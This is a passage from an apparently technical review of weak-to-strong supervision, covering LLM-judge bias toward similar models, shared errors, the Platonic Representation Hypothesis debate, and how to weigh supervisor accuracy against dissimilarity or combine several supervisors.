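Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and marks a model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. A weaker model is right on 60% of questions, including 5% that the judge gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 9%. The judge marks the 5% wrong and the 9% correct, so it overstates the model's accuracy by 4 points. A stronger model is right on 90%, including 14% that the judge gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 4%, so the judge understates its accuracy by 10 points. Kim and colleagues found on both leaderboards that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated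 that of stronger ones. Weaker models from the judge's own developer were often overstated the most.

A weak supervisor that grades a stronger student's answers will approve mistakes that both models make, so its feedback won't train the student to correct them. The more troubling problem is that it will also reject some correct answers because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in free text, without seeing the options, and had nine judges mark each answer right or wrong without a reference answer. They measured CAPA between each judge and each model on the multiple-choice versions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen right and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter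 Llama, although the Qwen had been right on 41% of the multiple-choice versions and the Llama on 51%.

More accurate models are also more similar to a capable judge and deserve higher scores, so part of the 0.84 correlation reflects accurate judging. After Goel and colleagues controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. At equal accuracy, a 0.1 increase in CAPA was associated with an increase of roughly 4 to 11 points in the judge's score. The individual estimates are imprecise because there were only about 38 models per judge. The weakest correlation, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge, has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.60.

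Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect control. Goel and colleagues also had five judges mark the free-text answers against the official answers. By these marks, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did better in free text than their multiple-choice results suggested. Five of the nine judges came from those two families. These judges may have given related models high scores partly because those models' answers were better, so the true bias could be smaller than the partial correlations imply. Goel and colleagues already had the data to settle this by controlling for the reference-based marks.

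Excluding judges made by a model's own developer does not fully remove the bias, since similar models from other developers can share it. Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote if their errors were unrelated, but would stay at 80% if they always made the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against true answers for each model it grades, but this requires the labels that judges are supposed to replace.

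### People as supervisors

Burns and colleagues warn that strong models may copy human errors more closely than they copy a small model's. This follows from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote, mistakes included. A model can better continue a forum post about the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains if it represents what the writer probably believes, whether or not that is true. A large model may therefore have one internal feature for what is true and another for what a person would say. Its pretraining data contains far less about how a particular small model goes wrong, so many of the small model's errors will act as noise that the student averages out.

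A student trained on human labels can fit them well with either of two rules. If a person's labels are 90% accurate, "this is true" matches 90% of them, while "this person would call it true" could match nearly all of them, so further training favours the second rule. The student might still learn to predict the truth first if that is easier, as often seems to happen early in fine-tuning, but nobody can count on this without true answers to check against. Collecting labels from many people would remove the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not the misconceptions they share.

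Direct evidence that models absorb human mistakes is limited. Goel and colleagues cite 2021 research in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Spiro compared how much the three models and the Metaculus forecasters overestimated the probability of events in five subject areas. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few forecasters could have consulted such a model, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. That correlation rests on five data points (p = 0.053), and both patterns are again calculated from the same outcomes. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, though the change could easily be due to chance.

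People who consult a model while writing labels could also adopt its mistakes. Spiro looked for this kind of influence among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. Their forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no further than he would expect from people moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated. These forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model.

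Low error overlap might not predict large gains if the student imitates human errors. For example, a labeller might believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, while the student already knows this is false. CAPA counts that question as a difference between them, which would normally point to a larger gain. But this is the kind of mistake the student could learn most readily, because it has seen so many people make it. Low overlap with a human supervisor would then be a less reliable sign of a good result than the same score with a small model. All 180 training runs behind the similarity finding used small models as supervisors.

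## Are neural networks converging on the same internal representations, and would that make all supervisors alike?

Large neural networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and this could help explain why accurate language models share mistakes. Convergence would not make all supervisors alike, because two models can organise information in the same way and still answer differently. It also seems weakest among less capable models, which act as the weak supervisors. Researchers dispute how far convergence has gone, because similarity scores depend heavily on how they are calculated.

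### Comparing neighbours and comparing whole tables

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks' lists can differ in length, and numbers in the same position need not correspond. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both networks and check whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

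Nearest-neighbour overlap does this one input at a time. For each input, we find the k closest other inputs in each network, work out what share of them the two networks have in common, and average over all inputs. Suppose two networks each represent six words by a single number:

| | dog | cat | car | bus | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | −5 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Network Q | −1 | 1 | −5 | −4 | 4 | 5 |

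With k = 1, "dog" and "cat" are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, and so are "car" and "bus", and "apple" and "pear", so the overlap is 1, the maximum. Unrelated networks would have an average overlap of k ÷ (n − 1) for n inputs, which is 0.2 here.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares all the similarities at once:

1. Subtract each network's average, so that its numbers centre on 0, as they already do here.
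2. For each network, fill in a table with the similarity of every word to every word, which is the product of their numbers. "Dog" and "cat" get (−5) × (−4) = 20 in P but (−1) × 1 = −1 in Q.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the 36 products, which gives 1,849.
4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both are 84, so CKA is 1,849 ÷ (84 × 84) = 0.26.

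CKA is 1 when the two tables are identical apart from scale. CKA's chance level in this example is also 0.2, so by this measure the two networks are barely more alike than unrelated ones. Q keeps each pair of words together but swaps the positions of the animals and the vehicles.

CKA can also be high when the two networks' nearest neighbours differ. Suppose one network places cat, dog and horse at −6, −5 and −3 on a line, and car, van and bus at 3, 5 and 6. Another network uses the same positions but swaps dog with horse and car with van. Every word's nearest neighbour changes, but CKA is still 0.89 because the animals remain far from the vehicles.

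### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, images and text are the shadows of the world that produced them.

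"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, objective and training data. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard vision benchmark tended to have more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models processed only the images and the language models only the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had more nearest neighbours in common with the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 out of 10 expected by chance. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

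They suggest three causes of convergence:

- A representation that serves one task can take many forms, but fewer forms serve many tasks at once, so more general training leaves less room for models to differ.
- If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may settle on different approximations.
- Networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. That would stop large networks from using their extra capacity to fit the same data in complicated and different ways.

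All three predict that large, general models will be the most similar to each other. Huh and colleagues say that special-purpose systems may not converge, because a narrow task can have shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.

### What remains after correcting the scores

CKA can be high for unrelated networks if their representations vary in many directions. Its chance level is approximately:

√(directions in network 1 × directions in network 2) ÷ (n − 1)

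where "directions" means the effective number in which the representation varies. Two unrelated networks with 512 directions each would average 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 would average 0.01 on the same inputs, whatever the networks' width. Larger models are usually wider, so their CKA scores can rise without any real convergence. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. More comparisons make a high score by luck more likely.

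Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the data. They paired images with the wrong captions, repeated the whole search across layers, and did this many times to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is:

(raw score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold), or 0 if the raw score is below the threshold

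Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the result weakens the case for wider convergence but doesn't rule it out.

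Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself mislead, because its threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the real similarity lies in other layers. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.077, so the larger model now scores lower than the smaller one. Shi and colleagues found a similar reversal in the LLaMA-1 language models, where the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

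The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the 10 nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, which may only require a model to group cars with cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) drew neighbours from up to 15 million images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With millions of candidates, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed stable. The models therefore shared broad categories but arranged the details differently. Recent language models also fell short of the alignment that the 2024 trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests.

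In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for larger-scale agreement without requiring equal distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with model capability after correction. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap.

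In their other, more informative test, You and colleagues gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the models. Under a setting that gives 39% credit for a 10% difference in length, the score fell to about 35% of its original value. Stricter settings lowered the score further and flattened its rise with model size. Models therefore agree better on which inputs are related than on how closely those inputs are related.

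### Two language models are a different comparison

Most of this dispute is about agreement between image models and text models, but the supervisors and students in weak-to-strong experiments are usually both language models. Koepke and colleagues found much higher agreement between models trained on the same kind of data. With up to 15 million candidates, pairs such as the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Six language models from different families also ranked the distances between captions within one image category in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

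So a supervisor from another family can differ only slightly in how it organises image captions. Captions are an easy case, though, because a model can arrange them sensibly without working out whether a difficult answer is correct.

Some of the similarity may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones. This is likely because two untrained transformers both place texts that share many words close together. Shuffling the inputs can't remove this effect, since the texts really are similar. A stricter check would compare the similarity of two trained models with that of two untrained models of the same designs.

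### Do like representations bring like mistakes?

Two models can give identical answers from different representations. Suppose a model's representation has two directions that vary equally. If a copy of the model stretches one direction tenfold and divides the matching weight in its output layer by ten, every answer stays the same, but CKA between the two models is 0.71. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simple linear network, training from different random starting points leaves differences of this kind however much data there is. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removes them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) likewise shows that in deep linear networks one layer can offset a change in the layer before it, so predicting one network's activations from another's doesn't mean that they compute the same thing.

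Inferring similar answers from similar representations is more reliable than the reverse, but only when the similarity is nearly complete. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as representational similarity approached 1, two models became almost certain to have nearly equal accuracy. But models with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes.

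*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested this more directly, using networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. By three measures of overall structure, the networks' representations were slightly more alike on inputs where their predictions disagreed, the opposite of what we would expect if differences in representation caused the disagreements. A neighbour-based measure gave lower similarity on those inputs, but the difference was too small to explain how often the predictions differed. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found that language models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

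CKA can miss the features that determine an answer because it gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose two models share the same direction for the topic of a question, and each has another direction, with a tenth of the variance, that it uses to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. Even if these smaller directions were uncorrelated, CKA would be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²) = 0.99. Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness, since right and wrong answers to the same question use mostly the same words and are likely to be close together in any model.

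Fine-tuning also makes models differ, because it determines which features a model uses for its answers. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, retraining a model on the other half of the data changed about 10% of its predictions. If both versions are as accurate as the average strong ceiling, their error consistency is only about 0.58, even though they started with identical representations.

Training models on different labels can also make them differ systematically. If one copy of a model learned to predict the truth and another learned to predict what people would say, their internal representations might stay almost identical, but only the second copy would repeat popular misconceptions.

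Researchers could adapt the ReSi benchmark to test how well similarity between representations predicts shared mistakes. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), ReSi takes networks that differ only in their random starting point and tests whether those with more similar representations also have closer accuracies and fewer conflicting predictions. A version for weak-to-strong training would use many supervisor–student pairs and measure error consistency instead of conflicting predictions.

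### Converging on the truth or on the same flaws

The Platonic hypothesis doesn't imply that weak supervisors will become alike. If strong models are alike but weak models are weak in different ways, small supervisors should keep making different mistakes, many of which a student could average out as noise. In Xue and colleagues' theory, lasting error comes from the supervisor missing things the student can express, so a supervisor whose representation moved closer to the student's would cause less of it. Convergence would matter more if strong models supervised one another, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

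What it would mean for those models depends on what they converge on. The table compares pairs of equally accurate models.

| | Each model's accuracy | Both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 90% | 1% | 0 |
| Convergence on the truth | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Convergence on shared flaws | 90% | 10% | 1 |

In the last two rows, the models fail on exactly the same questions, so neither can correct the other. That hardly matters if they are almost always right, but if they share flaws, each will confirm the other's mistakes on a tenth of the questions. Error consistency and representational similarity can't distinguish these two cases, and accuracy can do so only if the true answers come from a source without the same flaws.

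Agreement between vision and language models is the best evidence in these studies for convergence on the truth, because photographs and text tend to be misleading in different ways. But the models agree mostly on broad categories. Both kinds represent dogs and cats as similar, for example, which is little help in judging whether they would agree on a disputed medical claim. Huh and colleagues also predict that models will make fewer false statements as they grow, if their training data is diverse and captures enough about the world.

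Their mathematical argument leaves room for shared flaws. They consider a type of training that teaches a network to recognise which observations occur together. In an idealised world, the similarity between two observations a and b then becomes:

similarity = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would produce. The proof that images and text lead to the same similarities requires each event in the world to correspond to exactly one image and one sentence. Real text leaves things out and repeats false claims. If many pages repeat a misconception, a model that perfectly learned the statistics of those pages would learn it too. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, rather than lose them.

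Philosophers raise a related objection, that correlation alone can't settle what a representation means. If a person thinks "fox" both when seeing a fox and when mistaking a small dog for one, the correlation between the thought and what the person sees can't show whether the thought means "fox" or "fox or fox-like dog". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods behind the Platonic hypothesis have the same limitation, because they can't show whether a feature shared by two models tracks true statements or statements that are either true or widely believed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but rejects the inference that they are approaching an underlying reality.

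The evidence on language models supports convergence on shared flaws at least as well as convergence on the truth. Models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, which convergence on the truth would not explain. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the similarity that remains after training to common designs and data. Spiro offers similar explanations for the correlated forecasting errors of three leading models, and adds that developers train their models on similar human feedback.

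If the flaws come from shared text, an image model might catch some of them, since Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models organise fine details differently even when the captions are long and detailed. It might correct a language model on questions that photographs can help answer, such as whether two species look alike, but it could do little about a false belief with no visible consequences.

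## How should accuracy be weighed against dissimilarity when choosing a supervisor?

The more accurate of two candidate supervisors is usually the safer choice. A less accurate one is better only if its mistakes overlap much less with the student's and the student adopts correct labels much more readily than wrong ones. A developer can roughly check both conditions, but only with some true labels. Training on several supervisors at once may work better than choosing between them.

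### One choice, with numbers

Suppose the initial student answers 75% of questions correctly and a developer must choose between supervisors A and B. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simple arithmetic, not a published method.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Both supervisor and student wrong | 12% | 5% |
| Only the supervisor right (can correct the student) | 13% | 20% |
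| Only the student right (supervisor can mislead it) | 3% | 15% |
| Error consistency with the student | 0.51 | 0 |

The student already makes most of supervisor A's errors. Supervisor B's errors are unrelated to the student's, so B can correct more of the student's errors than A can, but it can also mislead the student five times as often.

As before, the student adopts a share c of the supervisor's corrections and a share m of its misleading labels. The student gains 13c − 3m from A and 20c − 15m from B. B therefore produces the better student only if 7c > 12m, or m is less than about 0.58c.

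| Corrections adopted (c) | Misleading labels adopted (m) | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 9.8 points | 13.0 points |
| 60% | 35% | 6.75 points | 6.75 points |
| 42% | 28% | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students gave the supervisor's answer on 42% of the test questions that only the supervisor got right and on 28% of those that only the strong ceiling got right. At these rates, A comes out 0.4 points ahead.

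We can rearrange the formula to show what each property of a supervisor is worth:

student gain = c × (student's error rate) − m × (supervisor's error rate) − (c − m) × (error overlap)

The student's own error rate is the same whichever supervisor we choose. Each point of supervisor error adds m points to the student's error after training, and each point of error overlap adds another c − m. If the student copies everything, c and m are equal and only accuracy matters. If it never adopts a misleading label, m is 0 and only overlap matters. When c is 42% and m is 28%, a point of supervisor error adds 0.28 points and a point of overlap adds 0.14, so accuracy matters twice as much as overlap. Supervisor B's extra 5 points of error add 1.4 points to the student's error, while its 7 points less overlap remove only about 1.0.

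The two rates are only a rough guide, because Goel and colleagues measured them against the strong ceiling, which had already learned the task from true labels. The initial student has barely learned it, so labels probably change its answers more often. The paper's average results are consistent with this. The supervisor was 4.1 points more accurate than the initial student, so rates of 42% and 28% could produce a gain of at most 4.6 points, even if the two models never got the same question wrong, but the actual average gain was 7.4 points.

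Some of the missing gain may come from questions that both models got wrong but the student learned to answer, which the accounting leaves out. This would favour A, because there are more of these questions with A than with B. If the student learned to answer a tenth of them, it would gain another 1.2 points with A and 0.5 with B. But if the missing gain comes from a higher c with the same m, B could be the better choice.

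A developer could measure the rates in a trial by training the student on one supervisor, then scoring it on labelled questions sorted by which model was right beforehand. B would be the better supervisor for the trial because it would give a more precise estimate of m. Among 1,000 labelled questions, B could mislead the student on about 150, which would give a margin of about 7 points either way. A could do so on only about 30, for a margin of about 16. The trial's rates would apply to other supervisors only if the student treated their mistakes in much the same way.

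### Errors that pass through the student

Supervisors can differ greatly in how many of their mistakes a student adopts. In the theory Li and Cai develop in "Accuracy Is Not Value", supervisors with the same average error of 5 can therefore leave students with errors of 3 or 6. In both cases, the supervisors' error is made up of a part of 4 and a part of 1, and a student trained on true labels would have an error of 2. A student that can learn only the smaller part of the supervisors' error ends up at 2 + 1 = 3. A student that can learn only the larger part ends up at 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors.

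The same problem affects how to weight supervisors when mixing their labels. Suppose supervisor R has an error of 1, all of which the student can learn. Supervisor T has an error of 5.1, of which the student can learn only 0.1, and the two supervisors' errors are unrelated. The most accurate mixture gives R 84% of the weight, and the student learns 0.70 of error from it. The best mixture for the student gives T 91% of the weight and reduces the learned error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the relative gap between these two weightings can be arbitrarily large.

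Comparing the supervisors' answers can't always reveal which situation a developer is in, as Li and Cai's example of two possible worlds showed. The example uses three unrelated patterns in the questions, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 equally often. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The student can learn u and z but not v. In one possible world the true answer is 0.5u + v, which gives the following errors:

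| Training labels | Error of the labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5/8 supervisor 1, 3/8 supervisor 2 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 3/8 supervisor 1, 5/8 supervisor 2 | 3.56 | 3.00 |

In the other world the true answer is −0.5u − v, and the table's values for the two supervisors are swapped. With equal weights, the student does 0.25 worse than with the best mixture in either world, and Li and Cai prove that no method without true labels can guarantee a smaller gap. A wrong guess about which world holds makes the gap 1.

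The table also shows why the gain over the supervisor is a poor basis for choosing one. The student's squared error is 3 points lower than its supervisor's when it learns from supervisor 2, and 1 point higher when it learns from supervisor 1. Choosing by gain would therefore pick supervisor 2 and nearly double the student's error.

### How many true labels are enough?

Fairly few can be, because the labels only have to settle how the candidate students differ from each other. Li and Cai show that the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most about:

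(average squared size of the labels) × d ÷ n

Here n is the number of true labels and d is the number of unresolved differences between the students that the supervisors would produce. The value of d is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With eight supervisors and labels of +1 or −1, 350 true labels would keep the expected extra error at or below 0.02.

Whether a student will beat its own supervisor is a separate question. In Li and Cai's simulations with duplicate supervisors, 100 to 110 true labels were enough to answer it for all the supervisors together nine times out of ten. When the quantities to estimate were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 quantities to 749 for 256.

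These figures assume that the labelled questions cover everything that matters. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of that kind, in which case a supervisor's systematic error there would go unnoticed.

The theory also has limits that matter for language models. It measures squared error and assumes that every supervisor trains the same student by the same linear rule with the same settings. This assumption fails if training stops at a different point for each supervisor, or if fine-tuning substantially changes the student's features. All the experiments use artificial data. Even with these limits, a developer needs some true labels to choose a supervisor, but the number needed for a real language model could be quite different.

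### What averaging several supervisors can and can't do

When answers are numbers and the measure is squared error, averaging supervisors always removes some error if they disagree. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published the exact relationship in 1995:

error of the average = average error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between each supervisor's answer and the average of their answers. If the true answer is 4 and two supervisors answer 7 and 3, their average of 5 has a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Each answer is 2 away from the supervisors' average, so the diversity is 4.

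The identity puts accuracy and dissimilarity on the same scale. Adding a less accurate supervisor to an equal average helps only if it raises diversity more than it raises the average error. However, this diversity is among supervisors, which is different from a supervisor's dissimilarity to the student.

For a student with a linear learning rule, training on the average of several supervisors' labels gives the same result as averaging the students trained on each supervisor separately. The identity therefore applies to those students too. In the two-world example, the students trained on supervisors 1 and 2 have errors of 4.25 and 8.25, which average 6.25. The diversity between them is 4, so the student trained on the equal mixture has an error of 6.25 − 4 = 2.25. The supervisors' own diversity is 5, but one point of it comes from the pattern v, which the student can't learn, so that point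 doesn't reduce the student's error.

Li and Cai give a condition for when another supervisor is worth adding to a mixture with adjustable weights. Counting only errors the student would learn, the average product of the new supervisor's error and the current best mixture's error must be less than the mixture's average squared error. If the errors average zero, the correlation between them must be below the mixture's typical error divided by the new supervisor's. For example, if the mixture's typical error is 2 and the new supervisor's is 3, the correlation must be below 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A less accurate supervisor therefore needs errors that are less correlated with the mixture's.

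Majority votes on yes-or-no questions don't follow the identity, and disagreement can make them worse. Suppose three supervisors are each right on 80% of questions, and each pair is wrong together on a different 10%. The majority vote is then wrong on 30% of questions and right on only 70%.

### Ensembles in practice

Most evidence on combining weak supervisors comes from methods that learn how much to trust each one. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compared several of them on data unlike the supervisors' training data, such as photographs from different cameras. This makes supervisors less reliable and makes their accuracies vary more. Their own method, RAVEN, works in two stages:

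1. It finds the questions on which all supervisors agree and trains the student's final layer on these, giving every supervisor equal weight.
2. It then uses all the questions and alternates between two adjustments. One changes the supervisors' weights so that the mixture matches the student's current answers better, and the other trains the student on the new mixture.

Without the first stage, the method could learn to give most of the weight to the supervisor that most resembles the untrained student, because that supervisor's labels are easy to match. Those labels would not teach the student much, and the method could favour them even when a dissimilar supervisor would be more useful.

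The table shows the student's accuracy in the image tests. The supervisors were AlexNets that differed only in their random seeds, except in the expert mixture, where each supervisor specialised in part of the data. The expert mixture and the larger version of RAVEN used seven supervisors, or five for the tissue slides.

| Training labels | Wildlife photos | Tissue slides | Satellite images | ImageNet, familiar data |
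|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor's own accuracy | 43.8% | 66.9% | 26.2% | 54.9% |
| One supervisor | 46.8% | 67.8% | 25.7% | 66.8% |
| Three, equal weights | 49.4% | 72.2% | 27.5% | 67.1% |
| Three, Bayesian weighting | 50.0% | 68.7% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
| Expert mixture | 49.8% | 70.0% | 28.7% | 68.6% |
| Three, RAVEN | 52.8% | 73.7% | 29.5% | 67.9% |
| Five or seven, RAVEN | 55.5% | 73.5% | 31.9% | 68.4% |
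| Strong ceiling | 94.8% | 97.9% | 59.7% | 74.5% |

Averaging three supervisors with equal weights accounts for more than half of RAVEN's advantage over a single supervisor on unfamiliar images. It raised average accuracy by 3 points, and RAVEN added about 2 more. Jeon and colleagues report those 2 points as a 55% improvement because PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%. Bayesian weighting, which estimates how much confidence a set of labels deserves, did poorly on ImageNet. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own code for it, so the result may not be good evidence about the original method.

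Equal weights were less useful for classifying text. In five tests on unfamiliar data, the student did slightly worse with three equally weighted supervisors than with one. RAVEN beat the single supervisor every time, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Equal weights helped a little in two tests of learning preferences on unfamiliar data. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen judged which of two chatbot answers was less harmful, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen learned from its preferences. GPT-4o preferred the student's answers in 61.4% of comparisons with one supervisor, 62.7% with equal weights and 64.0% with RAVEN, compared with 67.0% when the student learned from the true preferences.

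RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no true labels. This suggests that when supervisors differ mainly in how well they learned one task, the student's features often provide enough information to pick the best one. The result is consistent with Li and Cai, who show only that no method can do this in every case without true labels. A supervisor with a systematic error that is easy for the student to learn could still get too much weight.

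Supervisors can also learn to cover each other's weaknesses. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted boosting, an older technique in which each new model concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. They apply it to individual tokens, so it also works for written answers. A supervisor's weight in the combined answer is:

weight = log[(1 − e) ÷ e] − log[(1 − e₀) ÷ e₀]

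Here e is the supervisor's error on the labelled data, counted with extra emphasis on tokens that earlier supervisors missed, and e₀ is the error of the same pretrained model before any further training. If e₀ is 40%, a supervisor with an error of 20% gets a weight of 0.98 and one with an error of 30% gets 0.44. The process stops when a new supervisor does no better than the pretrained model. The method improved students by at most 3.2% on familiar questions and 2.4% on harder ones, so a typical improvement would be smaller.

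### Should the student learn only where supervisors agree?

Agreement between supervisors is an easily computed sign that a label is right, but selecting questions by agreement alone improves accuracy only slightly. In the image tests of Jeon and colleagues, training only on questions where all three supervisors agreed gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.8% for training on all questions with equal weights. Training on the agreed questions first and then adding the rest gave 50.5%.

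Supervisors agree most on easy questions, which a strong student can probably answer already. Filtering for agreement removes the questions that only one supervisor gets right, where its unusual knowledge might have helped, and keeps the mistakes they all share.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, try to limit this problem when training a model to check individual steps of biological reasoning. They score each step by how much its supervisors agree, then average that score over the 20 most similar steps. They sort the steps into four groups by whether each of the two scores is high or low. They aim to draw a quarter of the training data from each group, because steps with trivial agreement would otherwise dominate the easy examples. They can also exclude a chosen group's labels from the training loss.

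### One accurate supervisor or a mixed panel?

A panel of less accurate supervisors can beat a single better one if their mistakes are different enough. Suppose one supervisor is right on 85% of questions and three others are right on 80% each. On some fraction of questions the three are all right or all wrong together, and on the rest they are independent. That fraction equals the error consistency between any two of them. The panel's majority vote beats the single supervisor if their error consistency is below about 0.48. Three retrained copies of one model might not be different enough. The earlier estimate of error consistency between a strong model and its retrained copy was about 0.58, which would put the panel's accuracy at 84%.

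This concerns only label accuracy. A mixed panel might also make fewer mistakes that the student can learn, but image tests by Jeon and colleagues offer little support for mixing supervisors on purpose. The researchers repeated their comparison with supervisors of different designs, and with supervisors trained on different hospitals, camera locations or periods. The table gives average accuracy over the three sets of unfamiliar images.

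| Panel | Supervisor accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AlexNets with different random seeds | 45.6% | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| One AlexNet, one ResNet18 and one SqueezeNet | 42.0% | 43.4% | 46.0% |
| Five or seven AlexNets trained on different sources | 47.4% | 49.4% | 51.2% |

Neither deliberately mixed panel produced a better student than three AlexNets that differed only in their seeds. The members of the panel with different designs were less accurate, which probably explains much of its result. The panel with different sources had more members, and they were slightly more accurate, yet its student did no better. However, each of those supervisors had learned from only part of the data, and the comparisons come from separate experiments. Comparing panels with the same average accuracy would settle the matter.

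The same experiments showed a strong relationship between a supervisor's accuracy on the new data and the accuracy of the student it trained. Supervisors that differ only in their seeds probably make similar kinds of errors, so accuracy should be most useful for choosing between them. This result is weaker evidence for choosing between models from different developers.

### Choosing after training

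Another option is to train a student on each supervisor and choose among the students. The rule from Charikar and colleagues, supervisor error minus misfit, put their eight students in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true errors). Ordering them by supervisor size would have given a correlation of 0.76, and both methods would have picked the same student as best.

The best student's error was 1.07, compared with an average of 1.15 for all eight, so the choice mattered only moderately. The differences in error between several of the middle-ranked students were smaller than the variation between data splits.

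A more basic weakness is that the rule requires true labels, which a developer could use to measure each student's error directly. The rule saves labels only if the supervisor's error on this kind of question is already known. It can also overestimate the gain on yes-or-no questions, where the gain is usually smaller than the misfit. In Goel and colleagues' averages, the supervisor's error was 20.8% and the misfit was about 12%, so the rule predicts a student error of about 9%, but the actual error was 17.5%.

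Comparing students directly takes few labels when the difference between them is large enough to matter. If two students give different answers on 10% of questions, about 450 true labels are enough to measure the difference in their accuracy to within 3 points. Detecting the 0.4-point difference between supervisors A and B would take about 23,000, so a developer could reasonably treat them as equal.

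### A procedure for choosing

The steps below assume that a developer has some true labels and several possible supervisors. The evidence behind the steps varies in strength.
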